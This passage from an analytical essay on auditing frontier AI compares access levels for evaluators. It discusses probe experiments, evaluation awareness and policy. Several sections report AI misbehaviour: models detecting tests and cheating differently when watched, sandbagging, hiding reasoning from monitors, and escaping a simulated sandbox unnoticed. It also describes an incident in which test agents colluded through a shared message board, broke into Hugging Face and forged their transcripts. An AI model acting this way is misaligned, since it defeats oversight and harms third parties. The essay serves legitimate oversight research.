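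Internals also help an auditor search for failures. Researchers used the internals of an open model to design some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were both closed. This supports the case for white-box access, but it also means that an auditor who can only query a closed model can get some of the same benefit from open ones. She has no such substitute for fine-tuning access. Retraining a model on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training, and she needs permission to test this.

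Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could write her analysis using a mock version of the model, then submit the analysis to run on the real one. Or she could work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, asked what an auditor could prove with each kind of access alone. An auditor who has only the training data cannot tell how the finished model behaves, because developers can train very different models on the same data. The same is true of an auditor who has only the training procedure, or only the model's architecture without its learned weights. Only access to the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use. Cen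 and Alur concluded that black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model, is the minimum for a meaningful audit.

Reading a system's formulas can help an auditor question the company's design choices. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting, but she could not have predicted from it exactly what users would see.

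Queries are also practical because they reveal little about a company's technology and an auditor can reuse the same test on many systems. Cen and Alur wrote that human recruiters could hide their preferences by answering differently during an audit, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

That guarantee holds only if the developer connects the auditor to the real system and the system behaves the same way during an audit as at other times.

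The two papers otherwise differ less than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that querying a system is sometimes not enough. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit needs more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur want the additional access to depend on the claim being checked.

### Who has to be convinced

To work out what a claim requires, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a measure $g$ that is zero or less when a system $f$ complies. For a safety claim, $g$ might be the rate of dangerous answers minus the highest rate allowed. She then tests

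$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: g(f) > 0$$

Here the auditor presumes that the system complies and has to find enough evidence to reject that presumption. If she swaps the two hypotheses, she presumes a violation, and the developer has to supply the evidence that the system complies.

Suppose the highest rate allowed is one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, and the auditor runs 10,000 conversations without seeing any. If she presumes compliance, the model passes. If she presumes a violation, the same result is far too weak, because a model right at the limit would produce a clean run of that length about 90% of the time. She would need about 300,000 clean conversations to bring that chance down to the usual 5%:

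$$(1 - 0.00001)^{300{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

Congress and the Supreme Court disagreed over who should bear the burden of proof in *Wards Cove* and the 1991 Civil Rights Act. In AI audits, as in those disputes, the burden affects what each side will disclose. A developer that is presumed compliant does best by disclosing as little as possible.

Cen and Alur found this problem in New York City's law, which calls for a "statistically significant" audit without specifying what the auditor should presume. A test can produce significant evidence against a presumption, but never for it. An auditor who correctly presumes that a tool is fair could keep adding data without ever properly reaching significance.

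The framework can also help auditors judge when queries are enough. New York's law concerns selection rates, so Cen and Alur doubted that an auditor with a realistic set of applicants would need more than black-box access. She might need more to check a privacy claim, such as a developer's claim to have removed the influence of someone's data from its model. Before running either kind of test, she has to state her assumptions about how the evidence arises. For a hiring tool, she needs to know roughly who applies. Describing a realistic set of conversations for a frontier model with millions of users may be the hardest part of the audit.

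### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran an experiment in which they varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together, and measured how well the auditor did with each combination. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

The researchers' auditor was a small neural network called a probe. They trained it on examples with known answers, then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only a system's output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output. Further levels added activations from the system's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

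| | Fairness gaps | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 100 to 3,000 per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Internals | One hidden layer, for familiar lies |

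### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference, rather than the ratio, between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained each classifier on artificial data with five inputs, including the person's group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it.

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. On this scale, 0.10 is a difference of ten percentage points between the groups' selection rates.

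Ordinary sampling error explains most of this. Suppose a classifier selects half of each group, and an auditor compares 50 people from one group with 50 from the other. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

With two people from each group, it is 0.50. Seeing how the classifier reached its decisions doesn't make the sample larger, and the decisions already contain what the auditor wants to know.

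The result supports Cen and Alur's view of bias audits. New York's auditors often don't know applicants' race or sex, so better records would probably help them more than access to the model's weights.

### Catching a swapped answer

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer receives a query about one input and returns the model's response to another. For example, a hiring vendor might receive an auditor's test application for a female candidate and report the score of a similar male candidate. The researchers chose each substitute so that it reversed the classifier's decision but left its confidence about the same.

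The probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only the classifier's decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers lose, so the probe can compare them with the input it submitted.

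These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, which would be poor for a real audit. The average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than guessing at any level of access. Results improved up to about 100 queries and then leveled off, and a larger probe rarely helped.

The access the probe needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a version where the researchers used the most similar input with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence, the raw score was enough to catch the swaps almost perfectly. A more determined developer than the one they simulated might invent activations as well as answers, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder because many layers would have to be consistent with one another.

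An auditor with the weights could run the query herself and compare the results, as long as she knew the weights belonged to the model in public use. The experiment did not include that option, but it shows how Cen and Alur's guarantee can fail, since an auditor who has only decisions may be unable to tell which question the system answered.

### Detecting lies

For the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of true and false replies from language models. In the part they used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer honestly or to deceive. When told to deceive, Meta's Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a traditional dish. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and reply but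 not the instruction.

The table gives average scores across the four models for the largest probe, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| What the probe could see | 100 replies for training | 3,000 replies for training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer near the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five deeper layers as well | 0.94 | 0.99 |

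One hidden layer made a large difference, and the deeper ones added little. A probe with 100 replies and one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, so more replies could make up for most of the missing access but, on average, not all of it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The value of access to a model's internals also varied between models. A probe with 2,000 parameters that used only text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access had much more to add for Mistral's. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

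The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the layers and 3,000 replies, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user asks for help with something dangerous and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in that setting, no better than guessing. Extra training data slightly lowered the average score of probes with access to hidden layers, but not of probes limited to text and word probabilities.

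The researchers suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lying itself. The instruction leaves traces in the activations even though the probes never receive it as input. The dispatcher test with needlessly hard vocabulary has a similar defect, which a psychologist could find by reading the questions. Nobody can read a probe that way, so an auditor has to test it on new kinds of lies.

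### What the simulations leave out

The researchers trained the probes for the first two tasks on more than 1,000 classifiers whose gaps or swapped answers they already knew. No auditor of a frontier model has a thousand similar models with known flaws to train probes on. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers, who have full access and can then work out what an auditor could have done with less.

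Probe size is also a narrow measure of computing power. For the language models, a standard logistic regression with no hidden layers did about as well as the best probes, which suggests that this task needed very little computing power. An auditor of a frontier model would use most of her computing power to run the model, search for inputs that make it fail and perhaps fine-tune it. The experiments included none of that, so they are weak evidence that computing power matters little in such an audit.

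The probes also used queries that the researchers had fixed in advance. A human auditor can choose each question based on the last answer, which, as Cen and Alur point out, makes a test more likely to find a violation. A better method might therefore do more with the same access. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their results as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

Some of their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look slightly better than they usually were. For Mistral with text alone, the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78. The difference is small here, but it comes from the kind of selective reporting the Uniform Guidelines tried to prevent.

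### Finding a hidden objective

None of the three tasks required the auditor to find a problem that nobody had described to her. An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 came closer to requiring this. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while the team limited to queries did not.

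This is some of the most direct evidence for Casper and colleagues' position. But the successful team had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so we can't tell which kind mattered. If the training data revealed the objective, an auditor might have found it without the weights. And one team's failure does not prove that queries could never uncover a hidden objective.

Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that did not. Deeper access seems to help detect deception, but how much it helps varies widely between experiments.

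### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Black-box tests are useful because an auditor expects a model to behave in real use as it did in the test. If the model can tell testing from real use, the auditor needs separate evidence to support that expectation.

Hiring tests have a milder version of the problem. Applicants always know they are being tested, which matters little for a typing test because they can't fake speed, but matters more for a personality test, where they can falsely claim to be patient. An AI model might also do badly on purpose in a test for dangerous abilities, which few job applicants would have reason to do.

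The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before their release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognizes, $p_1$ its failure rate in those tests and $p_2$ its failure rate in the rest. The auditor observes

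$$a\,p_1 + (1 - a)\,p_2$$

Suppose a model recognizes 96% of tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real. The auditor would measure a failure rate of 0.2%, while the public would experience 5%. This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and it may behave the same way regardless.

Experiments on whether models change their behavior when they recognize a test have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by peralice, describes adding a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The writer called this work, done over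 a few days, "very tentative" and had chosen a change in wording that seemed especially likely to matter. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the environments that the writer's group had designed to catch it, but it then cheated on a real programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

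The two findings may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior both announced a test and hinted that the test was about conduct. Either way, a model's guess about what the tester wants can affect its score, much as an applicant's guess about the ideal employee can affect the score on a personality test. An auditor who doesn't know whether the guess raises or lowers the score can't correct for it by assuming that the model behaves worse outside the test.

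Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some American models, can detect when someone is evaluating them.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Auditors have often noticed evaluation awareness because it appeared in a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces before its answer. This reasoning is more informative than the answer alone and much easier to read than activations, but it is becoming less complete.

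凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they do this without being told to.

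In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

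In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How far internals can make up for this

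An auditor who can no longer rely on behavior or written reasoning might turn to activations. She could adapt the sycophancy example by training a classifier to distinguish a model's activations during tests from those in real use. If the classifier failed, she would have some reason to think that the model treats the two alike. The classifier would probably succeed on a model that raises the possibility of a test 96% of the time. She would then know that the model registers a difference, but not whether the difference affects its behavior.

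An auditor could alter the activations that seem to signal a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that similarly change a model's internal values rather than its input. But altering activations may disturb other things, so if the model then misbehaves, the auditor has to work out whether she uncovered its usual conduct or caused the problem herself.

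She would also need to know that her classifier works outside the examples she built it on. The lie detectors that fell from 0.99 to 0.67 show why, because their scores on familiar lies gave no indication of how badly they would do on others. An auditor can use a model's internals to decide where to look and to question a result that shows no problem. There is much less evidence that she can use them to certify a model as honest.

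Records of real use may be a more direct remedy. Hsu and Arnesen found the gap between tests and real use by comparing decisions in the two settings, much as an employer checks test scores against job performance. The comparison requires deployment records but no weights or gradients. These records count as outside-the-box information, and the developer usually holds them. OpenAI has begun to track the gap, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside its fixed tests.

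An outside evaluator could repeat the comparison only if the developer shared those records while protecting users' privacy. She would also have to match the situations carefully, since real tasks may be easier than test tasks. The method works only for behavior common enough to show up in a sample of ordinary use.

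## The access that evaluators of frontier models receive, 2023 to 2026

The developer of a frontier model owns the deployment records that would help an outside evaluator and nearly everything else she might want to examine. A private evaluator has nothing like the EEOC's subpoena power or a plaintiff's right to discovery, so she must negotiate which version of the model she may test, for how long, and who may edit her report.

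### Short tests before release

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public reports of developers and evaluators. Evaluators usually had black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, for days rather than weeks. In 2025 they got about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in detecting deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

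Developers have sometimes given evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues cite 2023 OpenAI documents as examples of fine-tuning on custom data and access to word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and explained how the filters worked and where they were known to fail.

Evaluators have received less information about developers' own tests. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance has some value, but an evaluator who relies on it must trust results she can't inspect. The Supreme Court rejected a similar assurance in *Albemarle*.

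By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that had let outside evaluators try white-box methods on a closed model or given them more than 20 business days. They had only public reports, so some private arrangements may have gone further. Testing before release has continued since, and AISI's December 2026 results on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 are among the newest.

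### Internal models at four companies

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

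METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report, although it had needed approval for some earlier reports. The companies could still remove or anonymize their own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without METR disclosing that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies besides the four started the pilot. Unposted bias audits in New York City leave readers with the same uncertainty.

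METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its website lists five companies, including Amazon, that have given it access and tokens for its work. A policy excerpted in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) requires staff to base comments about a developer only on public information. Developers would probably share much less without such a rule, but because of it, the public learns what METR saw almost entirely from reports that the companies have had a chance to redact.

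These pressures have not kept METR from publishing criticism. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. After reading additional non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report reviewed in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), so METR could also describe what the public version left out. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

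None of these three pieces of work needed a model's weights. They depended on documents and on access to the company's own systems.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

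About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on parts of Hugging Face's production system between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach for about a week because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

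OpenAI then invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues call it the sole external investigation and cite it as evidence of how little authority auditors have. "Sole" is slightly too strong, since OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But those advisers worked for OpenAI, while METR took no payment and published its own report.

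### What the investigators received

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their raw reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the material.

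The evaluators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents had done, but to learn why, an investigator would also want to rerun the tasks with one change, such as a clearer warning against leaving the test environment, which requires access to the model.

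Three people also could not read all thousand transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous label, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. They noticed no outright lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

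### The missing transcripts

The investigation was originally meant to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then added about 200 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators didn't know how much of the incident these covered. To check, on their second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent.

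OpenAI had said that assembling a complete set of transcripts would take substantial additional time, and the investigators had agreed to proceed if they could describe the gap. OpenAI later repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected almost 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

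On the third visit the investigators traced another 100 messages and found the likely author of 99. If the new set had lacked the authors of 5% of all messages, the chance of missing at most one in the sample would have been

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.04$$

This supports their conclusion that the agents in the set produced more than 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so they could read only a little over 90% of the activity.

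The additional data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, making the record show output that a command had never produced. They found such fakes in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators might have missed a more skillful forgery.

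Industrial psychologists never had to consider this problem, because job applicants can't rewrite the employer's records of the test. The other problem is old. Like anyone checking a validity study, the investigators needed to know how the company had chosen the sample, and three days into their work they still didn't know. OpenAI deserves credit for providing this information, but it had no obligation to do so.

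### Questions outside the agreement

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI's report describes much that lay outside those limits. In May, agents began leaving one another messages in Artifactory. Around May 26, an internal team noticed this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It fixed that flaw and resumed testing on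 July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach, and the public knows about them because the company chose to describe them. The outside investigators did not check this account, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Readers must therefore rely on the company's account of why a warning on June 27 led to so little.

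OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

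That statement helps readers judge whether to worry about what they can't see, but it rests on the judgment of people who hope that companies will invite them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this hope affected decisions during drafting and the negotiation of redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and that one who sees activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Someone who learns how to get past a safety filter could leak the method or use it. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Access also takes staff time and can delay a release, and the developer may have changed the model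 by the time a long evaluation ends.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of this with secure systems, confidentiality agreements and other precautions that are routine elsewhere. Financial auditors and drug inspectors also see trade secrets.

The need to protect technology explains some of the limits in the Hugging Face case, such as the cap on quoted reasoning, which competitors might learn from. It does not explain why investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly to an alarm. That assessment would require emails, logs and interviews, and little of what it found would help a competitor build a model. A company has other reasons to avoid such an assessment, including embarrassment and lawsuits.

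### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times what evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 received. It does not define appropriate access, but refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

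The trouble with this wording is that best practice means what developers generally accept, so if they all give evaluators little access, that becomes the standard. The Uniform Guidelines listed what an employer's report had to contain, regardless of what other employers were already doing.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under SB 53, because the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The agents broke into another company's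 servers during an evaluation, which suggests that the definition is badly drafted.

Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

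If the law placed evaluators inside a company, they would not need an invitation and could ask about an alarm on the day it sounded. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Embedded evaluators might come to share the company's point of view. New York City's weak enforcement also showed that a legal power is useful only to the extent that the government uses it.

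### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" precisely. They divide an evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine these into levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, and versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, and the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
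| AL2 | Fine-tuning and word probabilities | How the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning | Full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to the Code's three standards and treat AL1 as the minimum. The one-week tests of 2025 would be too short to meet that minimum. They argue that developers can already provide AL2.

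Separating the three dimensions is an improvement because a single label such as "black-box" can leave out important differences, such as how long the evaluator had. An evaluator with full access to a model for two days may learn less than one with only queries for a month. More access on one dimension can sometimes compensate for less on another. Word probabilities, for example, let an evaluator reach a reliable estimate with fewer queries, which partly makes up for a short deadline. But no amount of time with the training data will reliably reveal a backdoor that can be found only in the model's internals.

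The scheme is weaker in letting companies choose the level of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in abilities and AL3 for the largest advances. But outside evaluations are supposed to help establish whether a model's abilities have jumped. A developer that underestimates its model would choose a level of access that is less likely to reveal the mistake.

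### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor can test one model thoroughly and still be wrong about the risks a company poses, since harm can also come from careless security, bad decisions or a model the company never releases. They want auditors to examine the whole organization, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

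| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, and limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, incident records, decision logs, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
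| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommended it for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and others invested heavily.

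The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for their approach. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. Testing the model also would not have revealed that staff had seen the message board in June and let the run continue. An auditor at AAL-2 could have read incident records and interviewed the people on call, but might still have arrived too late, since only two weeks passed between the alert and the attack.

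The investigation does not fit any of the four levels. It lasted six days, which is shorter than an AAL-1 audit, and the investigators couldn't query the main model, which even AAL-1 allows. But they saw internal records that normally belong to AAL-2. An overall level is easy for the public to understand, but it works only if the audit is about equally deep in every respect.

Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates also look low. They suggest, with great uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days, excluding salaries. An incident produces more data than a routine audit, but agents' output is growing quickly, and reading it costs money.

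### Apollo Research's case for internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognize them. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it evaluates models for the leading developers and would receive the access it asks for. It wrote the piece with AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works. Staff from Apollo and METR also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has many authors, and Stephen Casper contributed to both that paper and Charnock's. The main proposals therefore come from a small group of people who know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

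Apollo's evidence includes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send queries can't edit a model's reasoning.

Models can recognize that they are being tested without mentioning it in their reasoning. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests.

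That goes further than the evidence, which is mixed even on whether models behave better or worse in tests. The o3 experiment also required less than white-box access, because the researchers changed text, not activations. The Mythos Preview figures are better support for inspecting internals. But Anthropic produced them itself, so they show what the method can reveal but not that an outsider needs to repeat it.

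Apollo asks that outside evaluators be able to see a model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. It also wants them to have the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer shows that outsiders don't need it. Under the EU's Code, in-house evaluators should already have activations, gradients and word scores where appropriate, so equal treatment could give outsiders considerably more than AL1.

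This last proposal is the most practical because nobody has to decide in advance which internals matter. A developer that says its model is safe because of what it found in the activations would have to let outsiders examine them, just as an employer that defends a test in court has to produce the validity study behind it. But a developer that must share every method it uses might choose to use fewer, much as some companies avoided bias audits for fear of the results. A developer that never examined its model's internals would not have to give outsiders access to them.

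## Access requirements for frontier model audits

Apollo Research would base an outside evaluator's access on the methods a developer's own staff used. Another way to decide what evaluators need is to look at mistakes people have made in judging hiring tests and identify the information that exposes each one. The last column of the table is inference, since the hiring cases do not mention frontier models. No law requires a developer to provide everything listed.

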